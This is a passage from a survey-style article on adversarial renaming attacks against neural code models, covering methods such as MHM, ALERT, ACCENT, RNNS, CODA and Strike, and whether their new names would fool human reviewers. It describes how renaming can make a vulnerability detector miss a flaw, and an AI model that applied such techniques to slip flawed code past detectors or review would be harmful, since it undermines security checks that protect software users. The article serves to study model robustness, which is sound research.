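# Adversarial variable names in source code: naturalness constraints and developers' judgments

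## Renaming attacks on code models

A renaming attack changes only the names in a computer program to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer about it. The program still runs as before. Since about 2019, researchers have built such attacks against neural networks that look for security flaws, spot duplicated code, identify a program's author or describe what a function does. Many of the resulting names would look absurd to a programmer, so it is unclear whether anyone could use them where people also read the code. Researchers first found the weakness in small models, but Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* that current large language models also often answer according to what a misleading name suggests, even though the program's structure has not changed.

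### Why the machine does not care about names

An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a variable, function or parameter. The language restricts only its form. In C, an identifier consists of letters, digits and underscores, and it cannot start with a digit or be a reserved word such as `return`. A compiler needs the name only to match each use to its declaration, so replacing `total` with `x7` everywhere it occurs does not change the program's output for any input. Programmers call a rewrite with this property semantics-preserving.

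Renaming a variable must replace every use of it, and the new name must not already refer to something else at any of those places. If a function adds up prices in `total` and counts items in `n`, renaming `total` to `n` merges the two variables and breaks the function. Attack tools therefore rename variables only where it is safe. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack called ALERT, which renames only local variables defined in the snippet, accepts only new names that do not already occur there, and skips any variable that shares its name with a field of a data structure.

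*A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations* (2025) proves that renaming variables preserves a program's behaviour in Yul, a small intermediate language for Ethereum smart contracts. The proof compares a run of the original program with a run of the renamed one. If the same renaming is applied to the stored variables and to the functions that the code can call, the two runs end in matching results. Both runs can use the same limit on execution steps, whereas more complex rewrites can change how many steps a program takes.

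In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) collected 28 publications that had used supposedly behaviour-preserving transformations. Renaming variables was the most common, appearing in 25 of them. They reimplemented 39 transformations from four of the publications, checked samples of the output by hand, and found that 23 changed what the code did. The 39 include changes to loops, data types and function calls, so this result doesn't give a failure rate for renaming, but it is a good reason to check transformations labelled "semantics-preserving".

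Renaming is harder to do safely in a whole repository than in a short function, where every use of a name is in view. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) explains that names in a repository pass through nested scopes and imports, a local definition may hide a built-in one, and a program can inspect its own structure. For instance, a Python program that looks up an attribute by a text string will fail if someone renames the attribute but not the string. Most attack research uses isolated functions, where renaming is safer but researchers often cannot run the code to check. For that reason, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does not claim formal equivalence for its altered programs.

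### What code models do, and when an attack counts as a success

A code model is a neural network trained on source code. The victim model is the one an attack tries to mislead. Many victim models in this literature start from CodeBERT, a general model trained on code and English together, partly by filling in hidden words. Researchers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on one task.

In vulnerability detection, the model predicts whether a function contains a security flaw. A widely used dataset for this task holds 27,318 labelled C functions from FFmpeg, a video-processing library, and QEMU, a machine emulator. In clone detection, the model predicts whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In authorship attribution, it predicts who wrote a program; Yang and colleagues used 660 Python files by 70 entrants in Google's Code Jam competition. Unlike these three tasks, which produce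 labels, summarization produces a sentence describing the code.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gives a wrong answer although the right answer has not changed. The idea became familiar from image recognition, where an attacker can shift pixel values by amounts that nobody can see. Code leaves no such room. As Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, point out, every change to a program is perceptible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, give a formal definition. Take a program x that a classifier correctly assigns to class y. An altered program x' is an adversarial example against x if

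```
(1) x' obeys all the rules of the programming language,
(2) x' and x give the same output on every legal input, and
(3) the classifier no longer assigns x' to y.
```

No condition concerns how x' looks to a person.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs that an attack can alter so that the model fails. Yang and colleagues count only snippets with at least one local variable to rename. Suppose a vulnerability detector classifies 140 of 200 functions correctly, and ten of those 140 have no local variables. If the attack finds a renaming that makes the detector fail on 52 of the remaining 130, its success rate is 52/130, or 40%. The detector's accuracy over all 200 functions drops from 70% to 44%.

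An attack's success rate depends on more than the names. One working renaming is enough, so an attack that may try more candidates will tend to score higher against the same model. The victim model's starting accuracy also affects how to read the rate. Yang and colleagues' CodeBERT victim was right on 96.97% of clone-detection cases but only 63.76% of vulnerability cases, so the vulnerability calculation discards more than a third of the test set. Some of the correct answers it keeps were probably close calls.

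Papers also measure attack success differently. Yefet and colleagues report robustness, the share of correct predictions that survive the attack, so 6% robustness means 94% success. Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of programs on which the attack misleads the model by the share of those altered programs that are still valid. Counting validity makes a large difference for an attack borrowed from work on English text. It misled one classifier on 92.5% of 1,000 programs, but only 11.1% of the altered programs were valid, so its success rate was 10.3%. For code summaries, Duan and colleagues follow earlier work and count an attack as successful when the BLEU-4 score falls from above zero to zero. BLEU-4 measures overlap with a reference summary in runs of up to four words. This criterion is rough, because an accurate summary in different words could also score zero.

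### The first attacks

Yefet and colleagues attacked code2vec, a model that predicts the name of a Java method from its body. Their technique, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), is a white-box attack, which means the attacker needs access to the model's internals or to a similar model. DAMP adjusts the input while holding the network's weights fixed, unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error.

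A name is not a number, so the method first writes it as a list v with one position for every name in the model's vocabulary, holding a 1 at the current name and 0 everywhere else. It then computes

```
v' = v − η ∇v J(θ, c, y_bad)
```

where J is the model's training error, θ its weights, c the program, y_bad the wrong answer the attacker wants, and η the size of the step. The gradient, ∇v J, estimates for each possible name how strongly it would push the model towards or away from y_bad. DAMP takes the name with the largest value in v', puts it into the program, and repeats the calculation if the prediction has not yet moved to y_bad. When any wrong answer will do, the attacker puts the correct answer in place of y_bad and flips the minus sign, which pushes the model away from the truth.

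In the best-known example, code2vec predicts the name `sort` with 98.54% probability for a method that sorts an array. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changes the prediction to `contains`, with 99.97% probability. In a second example, a model fills a blank in C# code with the variable it predicts belongs there. Renaming `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method from the one with the blank made the model pick the wrong field. This model processes names character by character, so the attack could use any string as the new name.

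Yefet and colleagues limited the change to one variable to keep it small. They also tested a filter that finds the variable whose numerical representation lies farthest from the average of the other names and values in the snippet, and hides it from the model if the distance is too large. The filter raised code2vec's robustness from 6% to about 74% against an attacker who did not know about it. Many of the adversarial names therefore stood out numerically from their surroundings, but nobody measured whether they stood out to programmers.

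MHM, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier of Zhang and colleagues, takes its name from a standard sampling method in statistics. It is a black-box attack, which means that the attacker sees only the model's answers and the probabilities attached to them. The victims were two networks that sorted C and C++ programs from an online judge into 104 classes, one for each programming problem. MHM picks an identifier in the program at random, draws a replacement at random from a large vocabulary of names that do not occur there, and accepts the change with probability

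```
min( 1, (1 − C(x')[y]) / (1 − C(x)[y]) )
```

Here C(x)[y] is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y before the change, and C(x')[y] is the probability afterwards. If the model's confidence in the right answer drops from 0.90 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.20/0.10 = 2 and MHM always accepts the new name. If confidence rises to 0.95 instead, the ratio is 0.5 and MHM accepts the name half the time. Accepting some names that raise confidence keeps the search from getting stuck. MHM repeats the process until it has produced enough misclassified programs or reached a limit on the number of rounds.

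In one published example, renaming the identifier `sushu` (Chinese for "prime number" in Latin letters) to `maxindex` was enough to change the network's classification of a program. The name `sushu` was associated with one kind of problem in the data, and the network had come to rely on it. MHM does not try to keep new names close to the originals. Zhang and colleagues say they do not look for swaps such as `count` to `cnt`, because they treat all possible identifiers equally.

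Neither group asked whether a person would accept the new names. But in another early paper, *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) required their altered programs to be readable and plausible, and tested this with 15 participants. Their attack combines renaming with changes to loops, data types and library calls, so the study cannot isolate the effect of names. It still qualifies Yang and colleagues' later claim to be the first to highlight naturalness in attacks on code models.

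### "buffer", "qmp_async_cmd_handler" and "queue"

Yang and colleagues made their case with a two-line function from the FFmpeg and QEMU data. It checks whether a buffer, a region of memory that holds data temporarily, is empty:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{ return buffer->offset == 0; }
```

A model fine-tuned from CodeBERT classified this function correctly, but got it wrong after MHM renamed the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. MHM uses random substitution, which picks the new name from a large pool without regard to meaning or context. ALERT fooled the same model by renaming `buffer` to `queue`. It uses context-aware substitution, which picks names that a language model predicts would fit the surrounding code.

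All three versions behave the same when compiled. A programmer might briefly question the name in `Buffer *queue`, but a queue, like a buffer, holds data and can be empty. A "command handler" with an offset of zero makes no sense. The random name's length may also have contributed to its effect. CodeBERT splits long names into several pieces, and Yang and colleagues note that a very long name can shift the model's output for that reason alone.

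### Code as text for people

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as having two channels, which helps explain what the three versions share and where they differ. The algorithmic channel specifies what the computer executes. The natural-language channel, mainly identifiers and comments, explains the code to other people and has no effect on how it runs. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) had already made the same distinction, between an "algorithmic" and an "explanatory" channel.

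Programmers rely on the natural-language channel to save effort. Someone who sees a call to `quicksort` does not step through the algorithm to find out that it sorts. Casalnuovo and colleagues describe the reader as guessing the intended meaning m from the text l, with some probability p(m | l). Well-chosen names raise that probability and weird ones lower it, but neither changes how the computer interprets the code. A renaming attack edits only the natural-language channel. It succeeds when the model has relied on names for an answer that should depend only on the algorithmic channel. Large language models also rely on names in this way. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found in *When Names Disappear* that replacing informative names cut accuracy at predicting a program's output from 85.7% to 76.1% on one benchmark, although names do not affect the output.

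Because programmers write for readers, they tend to write what readers expect, and that makes code statistically predictable. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured how predictable. They used simple language models that estimate the probability of each token (a word, number or symbol in the code) from the few tokens before it, and scored the result by cross-entropy:

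```
H(s) = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁),   summed over i = 1 … n
```

The text s consists of n tokens, a₁ to aₙ, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. The negative logarithm converts this probability into surprise, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise, and a token with probability 1/1024 has ten. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token, so a lower value means more predictable text.

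Cross-entropy is an average over tokens, so one strange name raises it less in a longer text. If ten tokens carry one bit each, the cross-entropy is 1.0 bits per token. If one of them carries ten bits instead, it rises to 1.9. In a text of a thousand tokens, the same change raises it only to 1.009.

Hindle and colleagues compared English text with ten Java projects. The cross-entropy of English was about 10 bits per token when the model ignored context and just under 8 when it used several preceding words. Java was far more predictable, with cross-entropy below 2 bits in some cases. To test whether Java's rigid grammar alone explained this, they trained a model on one project at a time and tested it on the other nine. Cross-entropy was always higher on the other projects than on the model's own, so part of the regularity is specific to each project and its vocabulary. A name can therefore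 be ordinary in one project and bizarre in another. For example, a function called `qmp_async_cmd_handler` would be unsurprising in QEMU's command-handling code, because QMP is the protocol through which other programs control QEMU.

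## Which attackers need natural-looking code

Yang and colleagues argue that names like `qmp_async_cmd_handler` would make an attack fail in practice, because people still lead software development. A reviewer may reject such a name and keep the code out of the project. Their attacker, whom they describe only in a footnote, writes code with a security flaw and does not want anyone to identify it.

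This argument works only if a person reads the code before it goes into use, notices the odd name, and then rejects or investigates the code. Projects often skip the first step even when their rules require it. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues considered more than 30 mature open-source systems that claimed to review every change, and found that only two did.

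### What the patch study counted

Yang and colleagues write that reviewers for Eclipse (a programming environment) and Mozilla (the project behind Firefox) rejected 21.7% of patches, or proposed code changes, because of bad identifier names or broken coding conventions. They cite this as evidence that reviewers act on bad names. Their source, *Writing Acceptable Patches* by Tao, Han and Kim (2014), does not contain that figure and counts something else.

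Tao and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of 911 patches that reviewers had explicitly rejected, and read the review comments to find out why. Violations of coding style made up 9.7% of the reasons and bad naming 6.3%, or 16.0% together. Including missing documentation (5.7%) brings the total to 21.7%, which may be where that figure came from. These are percentages of reasons rather than patches, and one patch can have several reasons. In one example, the reviewer raised six problems, and the compilation error was decisive. Because the sample contains no accepted patches, it cannot show what share of all patches reviewers reject for their names.

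Tao and colleagues surveyed 246 developers, who also rated bad naming and style among the less decisive reasons for rejecting a patch, though easy ones to judge. A rejection in these projects is often a request to try again. For one Eclipse bug, developers submitted five patches before a reviewer accepted the sixth.

The study's example of bad naming is a method called `getActiveEditor`. The reviewer objected because the method works with any editor it receives, active or not. The name looks natural but is inaccurate, and a reviewer could object to `queue` as a name for a buffer for the same reason.

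Reviewers notice even fairly ordinary names. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* by Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) reports that 24% of 169 code reviews at Microsoft contained a suggestion about naming. In one of them, a reviewer found the parameter names `res` and `str` too vague, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. The same reviewer would very likely have noticed `qmp_async_cmd_handler`.

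Code review still misses many violations of coding conventions. Han, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2020), in *Does code review really remove coding convention violations?*, studied 16,442 review requests from four Eclipse projects and found that violations accumulated as the code grew. They also manually examined 1,268 requests in which violations disappeared, and found that a reviewer's comment had prompted the fix in only a minority. Conventions cover more than names, so this is indirect evidence about renaming attacks.

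Reviewers seem to rarely reject a change outright over a name. In *Why is my code change abandoned?*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2019) sorted 1,459 abandoned changes from four open-source projects into 12 categories, none of them about naming or style. The largest category, at 41%, was changes that duplicated others. This fits the Microsoft example, where the developer fixed the names and the change was merged.

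The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Yang and colleagues make. A reviewer may well comment on an odd name, and the comment will probably lead to a new name. That can still defeat the attack, because the new name may not mislead the model. If the project reruns its detector on the revised patch, the attacker has to start over.

### Who has to be fooled

Research on adversarial examples often assumed that attackers need stealth, even before it turned to code. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that many papers did so without describing a real attacker who needed it. One of their counterexamples is a pirate who crops a streamed boxing match to get past a copyright filter, for viewers who can see the cropping and do not mind. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem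 Space* (2019) accordingly lists plausibility to a human inspector separately from preserving what the program does, and calls this constraint critical in "many scenarios" rather than in all.

**A contributor hiding a flaw from review** has to fool both a model and a person. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who keeps the vulnerability while getting the model to label the code "non-vulnerable". If a reviewer also reads the code, the names must not attract attention. But natural names are not enough, because renaming doesn't remove the flaw and a careful reviewer can still find it.

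The new names do not always have to resemble the old ones. When the contributor submits a new function, the reviewer never sees the original names, so a replacement such as `queue` for `buffer` only has to suit the function and the project. But in a change to existing code, the reviewer sees both names side by side and may ask why a working variable needed a new one.

An unusual name can suit a project. Allamanis and colleagues built a tool that suggests more conventional names by comparing code with the rest of its codebase. They designed it to leave rare names alone in unusual contexts, because such names often mark unusual functionality. A rule that banned all rare names would therefore flag some legitimate code.

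A programmer hiding authorship may not need plausible code. Quiring and colleagues distinguish dodging, where the attribution model can pick any wrong author, from impersonation, where it must pick a chosen person. Someone who publishes code anonymously can leave variable names visibly scrambled, as long as nobody can tell who wrote it. A malware author who wants an innocent developer blamed has to hide the changes, because visible tampering would give investigators a reason to doubt the attribution. Quiring and colleagues ruled out obfuscation, which deliberately makes code hard to read, because people can see it and it cannot imitate a particular author.

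To impersonate a programmer, an attack should use names that the programmer would choose. Quiring and colleagues gave their attack two files by the target, from which it could copy habits such as recurring variable names. On average, 77% to 81% of the other developers could then pass for a given programmer, compared with 69% to 71% without the files. The attack also changed the code in ways other than renaming.

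Variable names may be only a small part of what fools newer models. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) found six of seven language models harder to fool than an older neural network, on which attacks succeeded 42.18% of the time. The most effective changes altered many tokens at once, for example by removing comments or reworking control flow. Dipongkor and colleagues require plausible code too, which makes sense for several uses they mention, such as copyright disputes and criminal prosecutions, where someone is likely to examine the code closely.

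**Someone disguising machine-written code** can fool a detector with a very small change. In *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) show a Java method that a detector classified as machine-written with 99.99% confidence. After they renamed one loop variable from `j` to `n`, the detector classified it as human-written with 99.95% confidence.

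If a student hands in this method, a teacher who reads it would have no reason to question `n`. A clumsy name might also pass, since beginners choose clumsy names. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, make the same point about English, where a sentence that looks fine in a small child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper. Yin and colleagues also consider developers who rename variables in generated code as part of their normal work and may not be trying to deceive anyone. For these developers, a "natural" renaming is one that people often make.

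**An attacker who publishes code that only an automated tool reads** can use any names the tool accepts. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of malware, which has to keep its harmful function but for which human perception may not matter. Coding agents that read a repository unsupervised are another case with no human reader. Names also don't need to look natural in code where nobody expects meaningful ones, such as JavaScript in which a minifying tool has shortened names to letters like `a` and `b` before a website sends the code to browsers.

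If a company's analysts read only the files that a scanner flags, an attack that fools the scanner also keeps the analysts from seeing the code, so absurd variable names don't hurt the attacker. The same names could expose the attack if analysts read every file.

Code that nobody reads may still need ordinary names to get past an automatic filter, such as the one that Yefet and colleagues used to hide outlying names from code2vec. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* treats this as a separate constraint, robustness to preprocessing: the attack must survive tools that clean up the input. Natural names help against a filter that looks for outliers, but they would not help against a tool that replaced every local name with `v1`, `v2` and so on, because the model would then receive the same input for the original and the renamed program.

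**A tester who wants to know how a model performs on ordinary code** has nobody to deceive, so the test should use names that programmers often write, even if they look odd to a reviewer. Researchers on program repair make the same argument. Programmers who know Chinese may often write `sushu`, for example, though it would puzzle many English-speaking reviewers. `Buffer *queue` would worry few reviewers, but programmers may hardly ever write it.

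Even with realistic names, an attack success rate is a poor estimate of how often a model fails in use. If a variable has 30 equally common alternative names and one of them makes the model fail, an attack that tries all 30 succeeds, but a programmer who picks one at random causes the failure only about 3% of the time. To estimate how often the model fails in use, a tester should therefore sample names in proportion to how often people choose them, and search for the worst name only to find out whether an attacker could make the model fail.

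### When a new name changes the right answer

By definition, an adversarial example leaves the correct answer unchanged, but attacks on English text often break this rule. In one example from Morris and colleagues, an attack changed a film review's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and "riveting" to "baffling". The model's classification changed from positive to negative, which counted as a success for the attack, although many readers would also call the edited review negative. When Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether such edits preserved the meaning, two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

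This problem mostly doesn't arise in vulnerability detection. Renaming a local variable consistently cannot add or remove a security flaw, so the old label remains correct regardless of the new name, and a detector that changes a correct answer after the renaming is wrong.

It may have been reasonable, though. A function might insert a parameter called `user_input` into a database query. Whether this is dangerous depends on where the text comes from, which the function alone may not reveal. The name is then a useful clue, and a human reviewer would use it too. If someone renames the parameter to `fixed_table_name`, the danger is the same but the reader has worse evidence of it.

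An edit can change a text's correct label without changing its meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a model that sorts texts into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. Detecting machine-written code has a similar difficulty. A method is still machine-written after a person changes `j` to `n`, but the label becomes debatable if that person also renames everything else and restructures the loops.

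The objection is strongest for summaries, because some of what a summary should mention may exist only in the names:

```python
def compute(width, height):
    return width * height

def compute(price, quantity):
    return price * quantity
```

Both functions multiply two numbers, but "computes the area of a rectangle" is a good summary of only the first. A model that switches to "computes the total cost" for the second does what a programmer would do, but it would score lower on a test that keeps the old reference summary.

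Du and colleagues use such a test. Like Duan and colleagues, they count a BLEU score of zero as success, and they take it to mean that the new summary does not match the reference at all. But unsmoothed BLEU-4 can drop to zero when only one name in the summary changes. "Check whether the buffer is empty" and "check whether the queue is empty" share five of their six words, but every run of four words includes the one that differs, so the score is zero. Smoothed versions of BLEU avoid this, but they still compare the new summary with one that someone wrote for the old names.

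When a model predicts a function's name, the right answer sometimes depends on the variable names. For the multiplication above, `area` is right with one set of parameter names and `total_cost` with another. But code2vec was clearly wrong when the name `ttypes` led it to predict `contains` for a sorting method, since `ttypes` gives no reason to think that the method does anything but sort.

For tasks of this kind, a natural-looking replacement can make a failure harder to establish than a nonsense name does, because a meaningful name may give the model a good reason to change its answer. An experimenter can limit new names to close synonyms, have people write new reference answers for the altered code, or ask a question whose answer depends only on the program's behaviour, such as what it prints for a given input.

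## How naturalness constraints choose new names

Before an attack can keep to a rule such as "use only close synonyms", someone has to turn the rule into a calculation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, write the general problem as a search for a set of changes δ to a program x:

```
δ = argmax { L(x + δ) − λ·C(δ) }   among all changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
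```

L measures how much worse the model does on the changed program, and "argmax" means the δ that maximizes the expression in braces. C(δ) is a penalty for breaking the language's rules or shifting the program's meaning, and λ sets its weight. ε is a hard limit on the size of the change, whereas the penalty only lowers a change's score, so a strange name can still be chosen if it misleads the model badly enough. Zhou and colleagues offer the formula only as a framework because it does not lead to an efficient method for code.

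In practice, most renaming attacks use lists of permitted names instead of the formula. A naturalness constraint limits each variable to a list of names, often 30, and the attack searches the lists for a combination that makes the model fail. The search is either greedy, making the best single change at each step, or uses a genetic algorithm that recombines promising attempts. The lists and the search method are separate parts of the attack. For example, Yang and colleagues also ran MHM's random search on ALERT's lists.

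The search can only use names on a list, so the lists limit how odd the result can get. But the search usually doesn't favor the more natural names on a list. It picks whichever name hurts the model most, even if that name is the least natural of 30. The constraint also applies to each name separately. A function with five variables, each of which can keep its name or take one of 30 others, has more than 28 million possible versions, and no constraint described here checks whether the new names make sense together.

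### Nearest names by cosine

The attack of Zhou and colleagues, ACCENT, targets models that write comments for code. It uses embedding similarity, which means that a model represents each name as a list of numbers (an embedding, or vector) and the attack looks for names with similar lists. ACCENT gets its vectors from word2vec, a method that adjusts each token's vector until it helps to predict the tokens around it. Names that appear in similar surroundings therefore end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

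```
cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)
```

The numerator multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Real embeddings often have a hundred numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. These vectors are invented:

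```
remove = (3, 4)    delete = (4, 3)    add = (5, 12)    colour = (4, −3)

cos(remove, delete) = (12 + 12) / (5 × 5)  = 0.96
cos(remove, add)    = (15 + 48) / (5 × 13) = 0.97
cos(remove, colour) = (12 − 12) / (5 × 5)  = 0
```

Cosine similarity correctly excludes `colour`, but `add` comes out slightly closer to `remove` than `delete` does. This can happen with real vectors too. Word2vec learns from the code around a name, which gives it little information for distinguishing opposites. For example, code that adds an item to a list looks much like code that removes one.

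ACCENT collects every identifier in the dataset and keeps the K names with the highest cosine similarity to the original name, leaving out names that the program already uses. Zhou and colleagues set K to 5. When Du and colleagues compared ACCENT with other attacks, they raised K to 30 so that every attack had the same number of names to try. Because the rule sets no minimum similarity, even the names closest to a rare name may not be very similar to it.

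Zhou and colleagues explain why they want the constraint with a pair of functions:

```java
float avg_velocity(float distance, float time) { return distance / time; }
float density(float mass, float volume)        { return mass / volume; }
```

Renaming turns the first into the second and changes which comment is correct, as replacing `width` and `height` with `price` and `quantity` did. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow only names close in meaning to the originals. This makes the `density` version less likely but still possible, because `distance` and `mass` are both physical quantities, and one could be among the other's nearest names in a dataset with a lot of physics code.

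In the paper's example of a successful attack, ACCENT renames the function `remove` to `delete` and the variable `index` to `index1`. Before the renaming, the model generated a summary saying that the method removes a member with the specified name from an object. Afterward, it generated "deletes a refresh from the specified name (does not exist)". Few programmers would object to `delete`. The name `index1` is slightly odd if there is no `index2`, though people do write such names.

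The constraint does not cover single-letter names, which ACCENT replaces with other letters at random. Programmers expect some letters in particular roles, so a loop counter renamed from `i` to `q` looks unusual.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, use fixed cut-offs. Their attack, RNNS, collects real variable names from public code and admits a new name only if it passes two tests:

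```
1 − cos(new, old) < 0.15      and      |length(new) − length(old)| < 4
```

The cosine similarity between the new name and the original must be above 0.85, and their lengths may differ by at most three characters. If no name in the collection meets both limits, the variable cannot be renamed, whereas ACCENT would still have its five nearest names as candidates. RNNS may rename the same variable several times during its search, but it always compares the new name with the original one, so repeated renaming cannot exceed these limits.

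The length test would have stopped MHM's change from `buffer` (6 characters) to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` (21). It also rejects some changes that a reviewer would welcome, such as replacing `n` with `count`, which adds four characters, yet it allows replacing `n` with `h`. In one published example, RNNS fools a model by renaming `b` to `h` in a short Java program that reads two numbers. The new name seems natural enough there, but it is no more descriptive than `b`.

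### Predicting names from the surrounding code

ACCENT and RNNS give a name the same vector wherever it occurs, so `index` has one vector whether it marks a position in an array or refers to a database index. ALERT also uses the surrounding code. Yang and colleagues explain the method with the variable `index2dict`. The replacement pieces in steps 2 and 3 are invented for illustration.

1. CodeBERT's tokenizer cuts unfamiliar words into pieces that it knows. It splits the name into `index`, `2` and `dict`.
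2. For each piece, CodeBERT predicts which other pieces would fit at that point in the code. This is the fill-in-the-blank task from its training. It might suggest `word` or `id` for `index`, `to` for `2`, and `map` or `list` for `dict`.
3. ALERT joins the suggestions into whole candidates, such as `word2dict`, `id2map` or `indextolist`.
4. It puts a candidate into the code and has CodeBERT compute fresh embeddings for the three pieces in their context. It joins these three vectors end to end and calculates the cosine with the joined vectors of the original name.
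5. It ranks 60 candidates by this cosine and keeps the top 30.
6. It discards duplicates, reserved words and anything else that the language does not accept as a name.

ALERT does this separately for every place where the variable occurs and then merges the lists. A name can therefore get onto the merged list because it fits one line, even though the attack will use it everywhere the variable occurs. For example, if a function reads a number into `result`, checks it and returns it, `input` may fit the line that reads the number well and the line that returns it badly.

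This method found `queue` as a replacement for `buffer`. CodeBERT's training code contains many pointers with an `offset` field, some of them named after things that hold data. The cosine ranking then puts the words closest to `buffer` first.

Long names cause more trouble because ALERT replaces them piece by piece. If the vectors of all the pieces have the same length, the cosine of the joined vectors is the average of the pieces' cosines. Suppose one candidate replaces all three pieces of `index2dict` with reasonable equivalents, each with a cosine of 0.7, for a score of 0.7. Another candidate keeps two pieces and replaces the third with something unrelated, with a cosine of 0.1. If the unchanged pieces count as 1, its score is (1 + 1 + 0.1)/3, which is also 0.7, so the two candidates rank equally even though only the first is a sensible new name.

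Joining pieces can also create words that do not exist. For example, a tokenizer may cut `swapBlank`, a sensible name in a sliding-tile puzzle, into `swap`, `Bl` and `ank`. If a model then replaces `ank` with `ace`, a common English ending, the result is `swapBlace`. The filter in step 6 accepts this name because it is legal. A dictionary check would not easily fix the problem, because programmers often use names like `ptr` and `fname` that are not in dictionaries either.

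Du and colleagues show more examples of this kind. Their attack, BeamAttack, also takes its candidates from CodeBERT, 30 for each identifier. On a Java function with a security flaw, it succeeded with these replacements:

| Old name | New name |
|---|---|
| `cookies` | `Cooks` |
| `param` | `ram` |
| `bar` | `ban` |
| `i` | `vi` |
| `foundit` | `foundait` |
| `doSomething` | `runNothing` |

`foundait` is not a word. `runNothing` is made of ordinary words that suit a method name, and `run` is a fair substitute for `do`, but the full name suggests the opposite of the original. `Cooks` breaks the Java convention that variable names start with a lowercase letter. A reviewer might dismiss one of these names as a typo, but probably not all six in the same function.

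The new names can also be real words that do not fit the variable. In the Java program where RNNS replaced `b` with `h`, ALERT renamed the integers `a` and `b` to `MATRIX` and `DAYS`. Java programmers normally write only constants in capitals, and a single integer is not a matrix. Closeness to the old name is a weak test when that name is one letter, because a name like `a` has almost no meaning to preserve.

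### Names borrowed from other programs

An attack that takes whole names from existing code will not create a name like `swapBlace`. ACCENT and RNNS work this way, but they draw on the whole collection of names. In *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) present CODA, an attack that chooses which programs to borrow from. They reason that a model is easiest to push towards the class with the second-highest predicted probability. If the model gives a program a 90% chance of being a sorting routine and a 6% chance of being a palindrome check, CODA looks for names in palindrome checks.

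CODA samples 256 correctly classified programs of that class from the model's training data. It replaces all their identifiers with a placeholder, so that only structure affects the comparison, and keeps the 64 programs most similar to the target. The original identifiers in those 64 programs are the candidate new names. CODA then pairs every old name with every new one and ranks the pairs by the cosine similarity of their FastText vectors. FastText resembles word2vec but builds a word's vector partly from the short runs of letters inside it, so similarly spelled names tend to score high even if one of them is rare.

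In the published example, the target is a function that sorts an array `a` of length `n`. One of the programs CODA borrows from checks for palindromes and has the parameters `t` and `len`. CODA renames `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`, and rewrites the `for` loops as `while` loops, which the palindrome check uses. CodeBERT classified the original function as sorting with 96.52% confidence and the rewritten one as a palindrome check with 90.88% confidence. Because the loops changed too, the example does not show the effect of the names alone. The new names are reasonable, and `len` describes the length of an array better than `n` does.

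CODA tries pairs in order of similarity, starting with the most similar, and stops as soon as the model fails. If the model fails early, the program gets only close replacements, but otherwise CODA continues to pairs that have little in common, because the ranking has no cut-off. The same setting can therefore produce close replacements for one function and arbitrary ones for another, depending on how hard it is to change the model's original answer.

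Strike, the 2026 attack by Duan and colleagues, also borrows names and ranks them with FastText, but it takes them from dissimilar programs because Duan and colleagues expect names from unfamiliar code to mislead the model more. It samples 256 programs, keeps the 32 least similar to the target, and pools their identifiers. For each name in the target, it then keeps the 30 pooled identifiers closest to that name by FastText. Duan and colleagues rely on this ranking to keep the new names plausible.

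That ranking compares only the old name with the new one. It may put `account` close to `count`, for instance, because one contains the other, even though a loop that counts lines has nothing to do with accounts. Duan and colleagues list fitting the context as a condition an altered program must meet, but they don't test for it when choosing names. They check the finished programs afterwards, partly by asking people.

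A name that suits the program it came from can still look absurd in another, as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` did. Borrowing names from structurally similar programs, as CODA does, makes this somewhat less likely than borrowing from dissimilar ones.

### Rules about style

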